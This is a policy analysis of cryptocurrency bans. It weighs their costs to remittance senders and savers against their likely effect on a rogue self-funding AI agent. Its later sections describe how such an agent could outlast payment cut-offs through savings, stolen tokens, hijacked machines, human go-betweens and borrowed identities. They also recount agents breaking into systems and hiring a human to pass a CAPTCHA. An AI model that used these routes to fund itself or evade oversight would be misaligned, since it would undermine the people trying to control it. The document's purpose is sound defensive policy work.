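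Blocking traffic only at national borders could split Bitcoin without stopping it. Wu and Neumueller estimate that North America had 36% of the hash rate in 2025, Russia 16% and China 14%. If each of the three cut its nodes off from those everywhere else, miners in the rest of the world would have the remaining 34%. They would find a block about every 29 minutes for up to six weeks, until the difficulty adjusted and the interval returned to ten minutes. North American miners could also continue on their own ledger. When the governments lifted the restrictions, one ledger would replace the others, which might invalidate payments that many innocent people had received.

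To prevent this, the participating countries would also have to block node traffic inside their borders. Even then, an agent in a country outside the agreement could keep making payments if it could reach miners there. Countries able to cooperate this closely could instead press the host to disconnect the agent's server. That would harm far fewer people, but they would have to find the server first.

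## What bans cost remittance senders and savers

Most restrictions on cryptocurrency mainly affect the people who use it, though an internet shutdown harms nearly everyone in a country. Many users are speculating, but others use dollar stablecoins to send money to relatives, protect savings from inflation or receive pay from abroad. A ban harms these stablecoin users more when their alternatives are worse.

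### Who uses tokens for ordinary needs

Most stablecoin activity still consists of buying and selling other cryptocurrencies. Among payments that serve the real economy, those between businesses make up about 40% and transfers between consumers about 25%, according to the consulting firm BCG. Consumer transfers are growing by about 75% a year.

Some people who receive stablecoins never exchange them for local money. *Competing Rails for Cross-Border Payments* (Du, Scharfstein and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a rental platform like Airbnb, whose hosts in countries with weak currencies may prefer digital dollars to pesos. A freelancer with foreign clients is in a similar position. Closing local exchanges wouldn't stop the client's payment, but the freelancer would find it harder to pay for rent and groceries with the tokens.

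Bolivia has published unusually detailed figures since it lifted its ban in June 2024. More than 252,000 people held cryptocurrency that autumn, according to Banco Central de Bolivia's *En cuatro meses, uso de activos virtuales supera los $us75 millones* (2024). That was about 2% of the population. Their most common transactions were transfers to Bolivian banks, followed by transfers abroad and online purchases. A transfer to a local bank could be a freelancer cashing out her pay or a trader taking a profit, so even these figures don't show how much of the activity was need and how much was speculation.

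In July 2024, Bolivian banks handled 812 cryptocurrency transactions averaging about 700 bolivianos, or $100 at the official exchange rate. By May 2025 the average had reached about 60,000 bolivianos, or $8,600, based on totals in Banco Central de Bolivia's *En un año las operaciones en activos virtuales crecieron* (2025). The dollar amounts would be much lower at the street rate. Still, the later average looks more like businesses paying for imports than families paying bills, even though individuals accounted for 86% of the activity.

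Prices are another sign of how badly people want dollars. Du and colleagues compared the prices people paid for dollar stablecoins on exchanges between 2021 and 2025 with the ordinary market rate for dollars. The table converts their averages into percentages.

| Country | Average premium for a dollar stablecoin | Average daily trading |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 0.8% | $83.2 million |
| India | 4.9% | $0.8 million |
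| Nigeria | 18% | $0.1 million |
| Argentina | 55% | $2.0 million |

Few people would pay 55% extra for a dollar if a bank would sell them one at the official rate. Du and colleagues attribute the premium to capital controls, not to bans on cryptocurrency. Evidence from Argentina supports this explanation, because people there could trade tokens legally. The premium varied widely around its averages, especially in Nigeria and Argentina. Some buyers were also speculating that their currency would fall.

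### Sending $200 home

Sending $200 abroad costs an average of 6.36%, or $12.72, across the 367 pairs of sending and receiving countries covered by the World Bank's September 2025 *Remittance Prices Worldwide* report. Small transfers are expensive partly because international payments have high fixed costs (Federal Reserve, 2026). Sending $200 from the United States to Lebanon cost $22.56 in the third quarter of 2025, and sending $500 cost only $3.81 more, according to World Bank figures cited by Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank.

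A stablecoin transfer has costs at both ends because the sender and the recipient each have to use a ramp, a service that converts between ordinary money and crypto. Adrian (2026), in *Discussion*, reports that IMF staff collected prices from 29 exchanges for 270 country pairs and found an average total cost of about 2.2%. On $200, that is $4.40: about $1.70 in trading fees, $1.34 for moving money into and out of banks, $0.96 for the blockchain, and the remaining $0.40 or so mainly for the exchange rate.

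The average stablecoin transfer therefore saves $8.32, or about $100 a year for a family that receives $200 a month. But a sender who already uses the cheapest traditional service may not save anything. In about a third of the country pairs where IMF staff could compare both, that service cost less than the cheapest stablecoin route.

In March 2026, Bank of Italy researchers measured the cost of sending 200 USDC in both directions between Italy and each of five countries, according to Payment Expert's *Bank of Italy finds no systematic cost advantage for stablecoin remittances* (2026). The total cost ranged from 0.30% to 8.96%. The table converts some of the results into dollars and compares them with the World Bank's average cost for all transfers from the same country.

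| Sending country | Stablecoin transfer to Italy | World Bank average |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | $4.42 | $19.92 |
| South Africa | $10.88 | $30.46 |
| United Arab Emirates | $17.90 | $5.30 |

The transfer from the Emirates was expensive partly because senders could pay only by credit card, with a 3.8% surcharge. The savings on transfers from Brazil and South Africa were large, but migrants in Italy send money the other way. Sending $200 from Italy to Brazil cost $5.40 by stablecoin and $4.40 through Wise, an online transfer company. Wise was cheaper in four of the seven comparisons. The BIS, a bank owned by central banks, calls the evidence on stablecoins' efficiency inconclusive.

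Some senders have found low costs anyway. The Mexican exchange Bitso handled more than $6.5 billion in remittances in 2024, over a tenth of the total sent from the United States to Mexico, at a cost of less than 1%, according to Spark's *Crypto Remittance Corridor Economics*. Spark is a vendor in this market, so its figures deserve some caution.

### What a ban adds to the transfer

Suppose the brother's country now closes its exchanges. He has to sell his tokens to a dealer, who charges 5% to cover the risk of a frozen bank account. There is also a 2% chance that the dealer takes the tokens and never pays. The dealer's margin adds $9.78 to the average cost and the risk of fraud adds another $3.72, which brings the total to $17.90. These percentages are illustrative, but whatever the actual figures are, an ordinary remittance company is cheaper once the extra costs exceed a little over 4%.

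Most families would then go back to the remittance company, so a ban would cost them at most the $8.32 they used to save. It could cost more for someone no remittance company will serve, for example because of sanctions or missing documents. That person has to accept whatever the dealer charges or go without the money.

Even where trading is legal, converting between local currency and crypto can be as expensive as using the hypothetical dealer. Bitcoinist's *Stablecoins See Largest Conversion Spreads In Africa, Research Shows* reports a median gap between buying and selling prices of about 3% in Africa in January, compared with 1.3% in Latin America. The gap in Botswana was 19.4%. A ban there would make very little difference to most remittance senders, because few would choose stablecoins at that price.

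A ban can cost the brother more in a country with capital controls, because he could otherwise sell stablecoins at the premium that savers pay. At Nigeria's average premium of about 18%, he could sell $200 in stablecoins for as much naira as $235 would bring at the official rate. If the remittance company pays the official rate, closing the exchanges also costs him that extra $35. Nigeria has let the naira trade more freely since 2023, so the average premium overstates what he would gain today.

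Regulation short of a ban can also make transfers impractical. Japan lets retail customers buy dollar stablecoins from only one company, which doesn't allow direct transfers abroad. Bank of Italy researchers had to route their money through a self-hosted wallet and split it into several transfers. They paid only 1.6%, but judged the procedure unsuitable for ordinary customers.

### A year of high inflation

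Savers without access to dollars can lose much of their money's value to inflation. In Argentina, prices rose by 211% in 2023, so peso cash kept at home for the year lost about two thirds of its value. Savings held in a dollar token keep a share of their purchasing power equal to (1 + *d*)(1 − *c*)/(1 + π), where *d* is the rise in the token's price in pesos, *c* is the cost of buying and selling it, and π is inflation.

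Suppose someone has savings worth $1,000 at the start of such a year, the peso price of USDT rises by 190%, and a bank deposit pays 100% interest.

| Where the savings are | What they can buy a year later |
|---|---|
| Cash | $321 |
| Bank deposit paying 100% | $642 |
| USDT, with trading costs of 2% | $913 |
| USDT under a ban, with trading costs of 10% | $838 |

In this example, a ban costs the saver $75 if she still buys tokens and $271 if it leads her to use the bank instead. The bank deposit would be the better choice only if trading costs reached 31%, which helps explain why people keep buying stablecoins from illegal dealers when inflation is this high. She pays the premium over the official rate when she buys and receives it when she sells, so she loses money on it only if it shrinks in between.

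At lower inflation, a bank deposit can easily do better than a dollar token. If prices rise by 30%, the dollar rises by 20% against the local currency and a deposit pays 35%, roughly the conditions in Turkey in 2025, the deposit gains almost 4% in purchasing power and the token loses almost 10%. A ban would protect this saver from a poor investment, although she might have bought tokens because she didn't trust the bank or expected a sudden devaluation.

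A dollar token also has risks that a dollar bill doesn't. USDC briefly fell below 90 cents in March 2023, when a bank that held part of its reserves failed. It recovered within days, but anyone who had to sell that weekend lost money. TerraUSD, a stablecoin that relied on a trading mechanism instead of dollar reserves, collapsed in May 2022 and never recovered. An issuer can also freeze tokens by mistake, and a thief who gets the private key can take them all. A one in twenty chance each year of losing everything would reduce the $838 in the table to an average of $796.

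In July 2026, professionals quoted in Hoy Bolivia's *Ahorro en dólares digitales frena el impacto de la devaluación en Bolivia* recommended saving in USDT only through a bank. This lowers the risk of fraud and lost keys, but it isn't possible where banks aren't allowed to handle tokens. A ban can therefore reduce the number of people who use tokens while making it more dangerous for those who continue.

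### People whom a ban might protect

Bolivia banned cryptocurrency partly to protect consumers. A central bank adviser warned that users could be swindled and lose all their money, according to Prensa Latina's *Bolivia*. His concern about losses was reasonable, since economists at the BIS estimated in 2022 that about three quarters of people who had downloaded cryptocurrency exchange apps since 2015 had probably lost money on bitcoin. Bitcoin's price later rose far above its level at the time of the study, so those who held on may have recovered their losses, but people who invest money they need for rent often can't wait that long.

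A ban doesn't necessarily stop the worst losses, as the Xinkangjia DGCX fraud in China showed. Fraudsters don't need a licensed exchange, and victims may hesitate to go to the police if their purchase was illegal.

Another argument for restrictions, based on El Salvador's experience, is that ordinary people lose little because they don't want cryptocurrency for daily use. The country made bitcoin legal tender in September 2021 and gave $30 in bitcoin to each citizen who installed the state's wallet app. The economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households a few months later. More than 60% of those who had installed the app made no transactions after spending the bonus. The government had hoped to reach people without bank accounts, but regular users were mostly young, educated men who already had them. By 2023 only about 1% of remittances arrived through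 cryptocurrency wallets, and in 2025 the government stopped requiring businesses to accept bitcoin.

The experiment is poor evidence about Argentina or Nigeria, though. El Salvador has used the US dollar since 2001, so savers there did not need protection from a weak local currency. Bitcoin is also much more volatile than a dollar stablecoin. El Salvador's experience mainly undermines the claim that people without bank accounts will take up cryptocurrency once it is legal and free to try.

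### The central bank's objection

Savers who sell local money for dollar stablecoins protect their savings but may weaken the currency for everyone else. A weaker currency makes imports more expensive and hurts people who still hold it, who are often poorer than those who switched.

As with the naira, it is hard to tell cause from effect. Aldasoro, Beltran and Grinberg (2026), in *Stablecoin Inflows and Spillovers to FX Markets*, get around this by studying changes in a country's stablecoin flows caused by unrelated shocks in other currencies. In Adrian's summary, a 1% increase in net stablecoin inflows weakens the local currency by 0.05% and widens the gap between the stablecoin and market prices of a dollar by 0.4 percentage points.

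These effects are small. If the relationship held for larger changes, a 20% rise in inflows would weaken the currency by 1%. Stablecoin flows can grow that much in a crisis, but a 1% fall is minor compared with the naira's collapse.

The IMF also warned that central banks would lose control over credit and liquidity if a large share of payments and savings moved to dollar stablecoins, according to crypto.news. A central bank fights inflation partly by raising interest rates on loans in its own currency. If people save and pay in dollar tokens, those rates affect less of the economy, and local banks have fewer deposits to lend.

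This is a serious argument for limiting stablecoins in a country with a sound currency and a competent central bank. It is weaker when the government causes the inflation by printing money to pay its bills, because a ban then keeps savers in a currency the state is devaluing. The Bank of Italy's researchers also argue that outright bans, as in China and Egypt, fail to suppress demand and increase the risk of money laundering. Their test transfers don't support this claim, since none went to or from a country with such a ban.

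### Why Bolivia lifted its ban

Bolivia banned cryptocurrency in 2014 and renewed the ban in 2020. Banco Central de Bolivia's *El BCB en coordinación con ASFI y UIF actualiza normativa* (2024) gives the official reasons for lifting the ban as modernising payments and a recommendation from GAFILAT, the Latin American counterpart of FATF. But GAFILAT had only told Bolivia to consider regulating cryptocurrency companies in line with whatever policy it chose, so Bolivia could have followed that advice and kept the ban.

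Economic hardship better explains why Bolivia lifted its ban. The country had been short of dollars since 2023, and importers and families struggled to buy them from banks. Los Tiempos' *A falta de dólares, la banca migra a las criptomonedas* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the economy minister, Gabriel Espinoza, said the previous government had lifted the ban "prácticamente por desesperación" (practically out of desperation). He has a political reason to criticise that government, but his account fits the timing, since the shortage began before the ban was lifted.

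Weak enforcement probably made it easier for Bolivia to lift the ban. Bolivians traded $46.5 million on Binance in the first half of 2024, almost all of it while the ban was in force. According to CriptoNoticias, the head of the central bank said the change legalised a system people were already using. Lobbying also played some part. CriptoNoticias reports that cryptocurrency users and a member of parliament had campaigned for years and were ready to go to court, although the decision surprised some campaigners. The central bank did not mention lost tax in its announcement.

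Trading on Binance then rose to $294 million in the first half of 2025. This was 6.3 times the earlier figure, an increase of about 530%, although the central bank reported growth of more than 630% in its press release. Some of the increase might have happened even without the change, because the dollar shortage continued.

Legal trading did not end the dollar shortage because, as in Nigeria, exchanges only matched people who needed dollars with people who had them. Espinoza said the policy had made the currency market more disorderly, and the new head of the central bank called it a bad decision. Even so, in July 2026 the government was preparing to regulate cryptocurrency rather than ban it again.

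### Why Pakistan changed course

Pakistan's 2018 restriction applied to banks and payment companies. In April 2026 the central bank let banks open accounts for licensed cryptocurrency companies (CNA, *Pakistan cenbank opens formal banking to licensed virtual asset service providers*). The companies' customers must keep their money in separate rupee accounts, and banks still can't hold cryptocurrency. A licensing portal opened in August with ten categories of service (Ansari, 2026, *Virtual assets licensing launched*).

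Pakistan appears to have acted more from ambition than desperation. Analysts quoted in Geo News' *SBP permits bank accounts for licensed virtual asset providers* expected the change to attract capital and bring existing investors into the banking system. Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan's Stablecoin Plan could unlock $400 Million in Remittance Savings* (2026) reports that the head of the new regulator claimed stablecoins could save $400 million in remittance costs. Pakistan receives roughly $40 billion in remittances a year, so the saving would be about 1%. A family would save $2 on a $200 transfer, which is modest but perhaps realistic.

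Business interests may have mattered more in Pakistan than in Bolivia. In December 2025 Pakistan agreed with Binance to explore issuing tokens for up to $2 billion of assets, and in January 2026 it made a deal on stablecoin payments with an affiliate of World Liberty Financial. Both agreements came before the central bank lifted its restriction. They show that foreign companies had access to the government, but not that the companies persuaded it to change the law.

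The old restriction had also failed to stop Pakistanis from using cryptocurrency. Chainalysis ranked the country third in the world for adoption in 2025, seven years after the central bank's order. A government in that position gives up little control by licensing exchanges, and it gains some information about their customers.

### What the public might accept

Bolivia's ban lasted ten years and Pakistan's restriction lasted eight, so people can tolerate such rules for a long time. In both countries, many people could ignore the rules, and most others had no need for cryptocurrency. Bolivia's ban became hard to defend when banks ran out of dollars. A new ban would probably meet the most resistance from people who already rely on stablecoins, and in countries where the currency is falling or banks ration dollars.

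There appears to be no published poll on whether people would accept a cryptocurrency ban to stop a dangerous AI system. General surveys about the risks of AI are a poor substitute, because respondents can call for government action without considering what they would give up. A useful poll would specify the cost, such as an extra $100 a year for a family that depends on remittances, along with how long the ban would last and how likely it was to work. It would also need to include people in countries like Nigeria and Argentina, since a poll of only Americans and Europeans would leave out many of those with the most to lose.

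## What a payment cut-off would do to a self-funding AI agent

A self-funding AI agent pays for its own computing power with money it earns, steals or receives from a backer. No government is known to have enforced a ban against one, so any estimate of a ban's effect has to draw on both what an agent must buy and what happened when governments restricted human users.

### Denton's proposal

Peter Denton, who works in the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division, argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that payment companies could help control AI agents. He wrote it in his own name on a blog for Bank staff, so it isn't Bank policy.

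An agent that runs on rented machines in several countries can't be shut down from any single place. But most money passes through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems, whose operators can see and refuse payments. Denton writes that withdrawing access to these services could work as a "de facto 'kill switch'" if agents come to depend on them.

Denton would separate agents' money from people's and restrict only the agents'. Wallets controlled by agents would have to be on a register, with limits on what an agent may buy and how much it may spend. Payment companies would control more tightly how programs connect to their systems, and would flag unusual payments by agents. The authorities would prepare powers to deny service to agents in high-risk situations. Denton calls this "reversible unhobbling". Unhobbling a model means making it more capable after training, for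 example by giving it tools. Access to money is one such tool, and the authorities could take it away. He suggests that central banks could hold the powers that affect financial stability and consumer regulators could keep the register, or that a new authority could do both.

These rules suit agents that have a known owner. Denton mentions an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post journalist without asking him to confirm. A spending cap might have prevented that. A rogue agent has no owner to register its wallet. Registration would hinder it only if companies refused all unregistered wallets, and then people with self-hosted wallets would have to prove that they weren't agents.

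### Whether ramps can control an agent that uses cryptocurrency

Denton accepts that an agent could hold cryptocurrency outside the banks. But he says that most hiring and purchasing still involves regulated finance, and that the services that convert between cryptocurrency and ordinary money remain chokepoints. He also expects decentralised networks to concentrate around a few exchanges and stablecoin issuers.

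He is right about concentration, as stablecoins and Ethereum's block builders show. But a large company can stop a payment only if the customer has nowhere else to go. Tether can block any transfer of USDT, while even the largest builders can usually only delay a payment. Exchanges fall in between, because a customer cut off from a large one can usually find a smaller one that is more expensive or less safe.

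Marino and Juels also treat ramps and companies that store customers' keys as control points, though they expect some agents to learn to avoid the stricter ones. They add that the spread of stablecoins may reduce the need for exchanges, since people can spend the tokens directly. If an agent pays its host in USDT and the host sells the tokens, the exchange checks the host's identity but learns little about who paid the host, which may be an honest company with thousands of customers.

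Banks have trouble even with agents inside their own systems. Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says as US Banks Let Agents Operate* summarises an October 2026 Axios report that agents are logging in to accounts at large American banks with their owners' permission and passwords, though most of the banks don't allow this. The banks struggle to tell whether the customer authorised what an agent does once logged in. JPMorgan's chief executive has announced a ban on outside agents in customer accounts, but an agent with the right password can look much like the customer.

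Denton claims only that enforcement could create enough friction, not that it would be perfect. Ramps can probably do that by making an agent's money more expensive to use. How much friction is enough depends on the agent's profit.

### When an agent can pay its bills

*Self-Sovereign Agent* counts an agent as self-funding if its expected revenue covers the cost of running its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Restrictions on payments make this harder in two ways. The agent loses a share *f* of its income while moving money, through fees, bad exchange rates and fraud. Suppliers also add a mark-up *m* for the trouble and risk of accepting its tokens. If *R* is the agent's income and *C* is what its supplies would normally cost, it covers its costs when

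*R*(1 − *f*) ≥ *C*(1 + *m*)

A hypothetical agent earns $10,000 a month and has normal costs of $6,000. If it loses 12% of its income and pays a 20% mark-up on its costs, it has $8,800 to cover $7,200, so it survives. If it loses 30% of its income and pays a 50% mark-up, it has $7,000 to cover $9,000, so it fails.

A cost of $6,000 is plausible for one copy of a fairly capable model. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B runs on two H100 chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, or about $3,700 to $5,800 a month if used continuously. Two smaller Qwen models each need only one A100, an older chip that rents for $730 to $1,460 a month. If an agent could earn $10,000 with one of these smaller models, it would easily survive the harsher restrictions.

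The income is much more doubtful. *Self-Sovereign Agent* finds limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long. It cites the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which a leading agent succeeded at only 2.5% of freelance projects. Models have improved a lot since then, so this figure is probably out of date. It also cites a user's report that his agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. That is about $870 a month, just enough to rent an A100 at the lowest price. Even the milder restrictions could stop an agent that barely breaks even, because they would leave it with $760 and raise its bill to $880.

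A 30% loss would be high by past standards. The Binance hackers lost about 9% when they laundered money on Tron, even though issuers and investigators were chasing them. There is much less evidence about *m*, because no one seems to have published figures on what hosts charge for accepting tokens under a ban. But *m* depends partly on the ramps, since a host that loses 20% whenever it sells tokens has to charge 25% more to receive the same amount. Closing ramps can raise an agent's costs even if the agent never uses one.

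### Savings, theft and human help

An agent that can't cover its monthly bill may still last a long time. The table uses the same hypothetical agent under the harsher restrictions, with a 30% loss and a 50% mark-up. It assumes that the whole bill is for computing power.

| What the agent has | Available each month | Monthly bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | $7,000 | $9,000 | Fails |
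| $100,000 in savings | $7,000 plus savings | $9,000 | Lasts 35 months |
| Stolen machines for half its needs | $7,000 | $4,500 | Survives |
| A person who rents servers for it | $7,000 | $6,000 | Survives |

The agent loses 30% of its savings when it moves them, which leaves $70,000 to cover a shortfall of $2,000 a month. It would lose the same share of any tokens it stole, but a theft of $1 million could still pay the full $9,000 monthly bill for more than six years without any earnings. Freezing the tokens soon after the theft would do far more to stop the agent than making trade more expensive.

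In the last row, a person sells the agent's tokens and rents the servers in her own name at the normal price. She could keep $1,000 a month as a fee. A ban would therefore create work for go-betweens, much as China's ban did for brokers. But the police can arrest a go-between, and she can steal the agent's money. A cryptocurrency ban would do even less to stop a backer who pays for the servers with her own money, because the agent wouldn't need any cryptocurrency.

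Even if the agent survives the restrictions, they slow its growth. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that a group of copies persists if new copies appear faster than people shut them down. Suppose each new copy needs one month's bill paid in advance. Without restrictions, the agent in the example has $4,000 left over each month and can pay for a copy every month and a half. Under the milder restrictions, it has $1,600 left over each month, a copy costs $7,200, and it needs four and a half months to pay for one. If investigators took three months on average to find and shut down each copy, the number of copies would grow without restrictions and shrink under the milder ones. This assumes that every copy earns as much as the original, which is unlikely if the copies compete for the same work.

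*Self-Sovereign Agent* concludes that control by cloud companies, platforms and governments "affects prevalence, not existence". That is a reasonable argument against expecting a ban to eliminate such agents, but the harm they do could depend heavily on how many copies there are.

### How agents differ from people who got round bans

In Nigeria, India and China, people got round restrictions partly through their own bank accounts and personal contacts, which an agent lacks. A mutual acquaintance may be able to put pressure on a broker who cheats. An agent also can't meet a dealer to hand over cash. It would mostly have to deal with strangers, who could steal from it without much fear of the police.

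An agent doesn't need to pay for rent or groceries, so it might get by using only services that accept cryptocurrency. Closed exchanges and frozen bank accounts would then affect it less than they would a person.

Agents can also try many routes at once. If a service wrongly accepts one application in a hundred, a person would probably give up before getting through, but a program could keep applying. But this persistence can expose the agent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* suggests watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of servers, and Marino and Juels propose checking blockchain transactions for signs of agents.

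An agent can hire people to do what it can't do itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes RentaHuman, a platform where agents hire people for physical tasks. Denton recalls that in 2023 GPT-4 hired a worker through Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Some workers might not know they were helping a rogue agent. Each would take a share of the money, and some might report the job if they became suspicious.

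Most human traders can also wait. Someone who wants to buy bitcoin may lose little by delaying the purchase for three months, but an agent that misses a payment can lose its server. It could keep a copy of itself in cheap storage, but that copy would not run until a person or another program restarted it.

### Checking who rents the computers

Governments could instead focus on what the agent buys. If cloud companies had to check their customers' identities, an agent would face the same obstacle whether it paid in bitcoin, stablecoins or dollars. The public cloud market is also concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlling more than three quarters of it, according to *Can Europe’s Digital Markets Act and Data Act Rein in Cloud Hyperscalers?* (Tyagi, 2026). The models that Black and colleagues tested for self-replication had particular trouble with identity checks.

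The United States has considered such checks for reasons unrelated to rogue agents. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to establish which customers were foreign. According to *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, by the civil liberties group CDT, the companies would have had to record foreign customers' names, addresses, phone numbers, internet addresses and any cryptocurrency wallets used for payment. CDT supported the aim of preventing malicious use, but objected that the proposal would have made companies keep too much data for too long and disclose some of it to the government without the legal process that American privacy law requires.

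Since November 2026, a narrower rule has required suppliers of advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. This gives data centres a strong reason to find out who their customers are.

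But the rule targets very large customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined power. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. An agent that rents two would be far below it. Lowering the threshold enough to cover that agent would also cover students, small companies and hobbyists.

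The burden on those customers might be small, because many already pay by card and give their names. Journalists and dissidents who need anonymous servers would lose more. An agent could still use someone else's identity, rent from a small host abroad or break into a machine. The checks would also become less effective as capable models began to run on cheaper hardware, because the agent could rent from more places.

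### Comparing the measures

The table rates each measure against a rogue agent that hides its identity and pays for its own servers. The harm ratings are judgments.

| Measure | What it stops | Speed | Coordination needed | Likely displacement | Harm to others | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin freeze | One issuer's tokens at known addresses | Hours | One issuer | To bitcoin or ether | Low, unless the address is wrong | Easy until the issuer destroys the tokens |
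| Registered agent wallets and caps | Overspending by authorised agents | Months to set up | Banks, exchanges and payment firms | To unregistered wallets | Moderate if people must prove they are human | Easy |
| Action against one exchange | Trading and withdrawals there | Often years | A few countries | To a successor | Moderate for its customers | Hard after a closure |
| Ban on banks serving exchanges | Direct transfers to exchanges | Days to months | One central bank | To peer-to-peer trading | Moderate: frozen accounts and higher costs | Easy in law, but closed exchanges may not return |
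| Ban on all trading | Much casual trading | Months | Many agencies, and many countries to stop an agent | To brokers and foreign exchanges | High for savers and some families | Easy in law, slow in practice |
| Privacy-coin delisting | Purchases at large exchanges | Weeks to months | Most large exchanges | To small exchanges and direct trades | Moderate loss of privacy | Easy |
| Mining ban | Very little after a few weeks | Weeks | Nearly every mining country | To other countries and hidden sites | High for miners, and for places with weak power grids | Slow |
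| Transaction filtering | Payments from known addresses, usually for minutes at most | Hours to days | Nearly all block builders | To builders that don't filter | Low, unless the network splits | Easy |
| Internet shutdown | Most residents' access | Hours | Nearly every country where the agent could run | To satellite links and servers abroad | Very high | Connections return, but lost income doesn't |
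| Identity checks at cloud providers | Anonymous rental of servers | Months to set up | Three large companies, then many small ones | To small hosts, borrowed identities and stolen machines | Low to moderate loss of privacy | Easy, except for data already collected |

The fastest low-harm measures require a known address. Cloud checks and trading bans don't need one, but the checks apply only to people who rent computers, and a trading ban applies to everyone who uses cryptocurrency.

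### The case for an emergency ban

Suppose an agent is copying itself and causing serious harm. Investigators know only a few of its addresses, so they can't freeze the rest of its money, and cloud checks would take months to introduce. A temporary ban on all cryptocurrency trading wouldn't require them to identify the money first. If the ban stopped some copies by cutting off their funds and slowed the others, investigators would have more time to find the rest. Most people could wait a few weeks for their tokens, and that delay might be worth accepting to prevent a catastrophe.

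This argument assumes that the agent depends on payments and has few substitutes for them, that enough states would act together, and that the delay would be useful.

Agents may not need to pay for the machines they use. Alibaba's ROME agent misused the machines it was training on, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without paying for anything. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that agents could spread by breaking into machines on their own initiative. The owner of a hijacked machine may notice and shut it down, so an agent might prefer to rent. But a ban that made renting impossible would give the agent more reason to break in, which could increase the number of victims.

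Substitutes for exchanges have appeared after every major trading restriction, usually at a moderate extra cost. A worldwide ban might work better than national bans. Prices would probably collapse, which would shrink an agent's savings, and hosts would be reluctant to accept tokens they couldn't sell. Governments could also ask Tether and Circle to use the pause functions in their contracts, which can stop every transfer of a token on a given blockchain. Agents' payment systems run mostly on stablecoins, so this might be the quickest blanket measure. But it would also freeze the savings of people in Argentina and Nigeria, and an agent that had already switched to ether could keep making payments.

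The ban would have to come as a surprise. If governments debated it in public for a month, the agent could use that time to pay its hosts for a year in advance.

Enough states seem unlikely to agree quickly on a payment cut-off. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that once self-copying agents are loose, no party has the authority to shut them down everywhere. Most countries in FATF's survey permit cryptocurrency, and Bolivia and Pakistan have recently loosened their rules. In the United States, Congress passed a law in 2025 that regulates stablecoins rather than banning them. Fox Business' *US crypto regulation stalls as lawmakers warn of falling behind global competitors* reports that groups backed by the crypto industry spent $40 million to defeat a critic in a single 2024 Senate race.

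Even strong critics of the industry tend to ask for tighter controls on exchanging cryptocurrency for ordinary money, rather than a ban. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged Congress in July 2026 to require identity checks and create a "closed-loop market" for companies that comply, according to *Attorney General James Urges Congress to Strengthen Oversight of Cryptocurrency Companies*. A visible disaster could build political support for a ban, but any country that didn't join would attract both cryptocurrency trading and the AI agent.

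A delay helps only if investigators can use the time. They might persuade hosts to search for copies of the model, or fix the software flaws that the agent exploits. But a ban can also deprive investigators of evidence. A payment to a hosting company is a clue to where the agent is running, and investigators who know one of the agent's cryptocurrency addresses may learn more by watching it than by cutting it off. If a ban pushed the agent towards private dealers or Monero, they could lose track of its payments.

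Governments might try to reduce the harm by exempting people who prove they are human, but the test would have to be very accurate. Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, says that 52 million Americans use cryptocurrency, though he has an interest in a high figure. Suppose each of them has one wallet and rogue agents control another 1,000. A test that caught 99% of the agents' wallets and wrongly flagged 1% of the people's would block 990 agent wallets and 520,000 human ones, or about 525 people for each agent wallet. Marino and Juels suggest asking for evidence of human approval, such as a fingerprint or face scan, only when a payment looks unusual. This would bother fewer people, but they acknowledge that an agent might trick a person into approving.

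An emergency ban also needs a way to end. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes copies of an agent that keep running after their owner believes they have all been shut down. Nobody could be sure that the last copy had stopped, so a ban meant to last until then could continue indefinitely. A fixed limit, such as 30 days, would protect the public better, but an agent with a month's savings could wait for it to expire.
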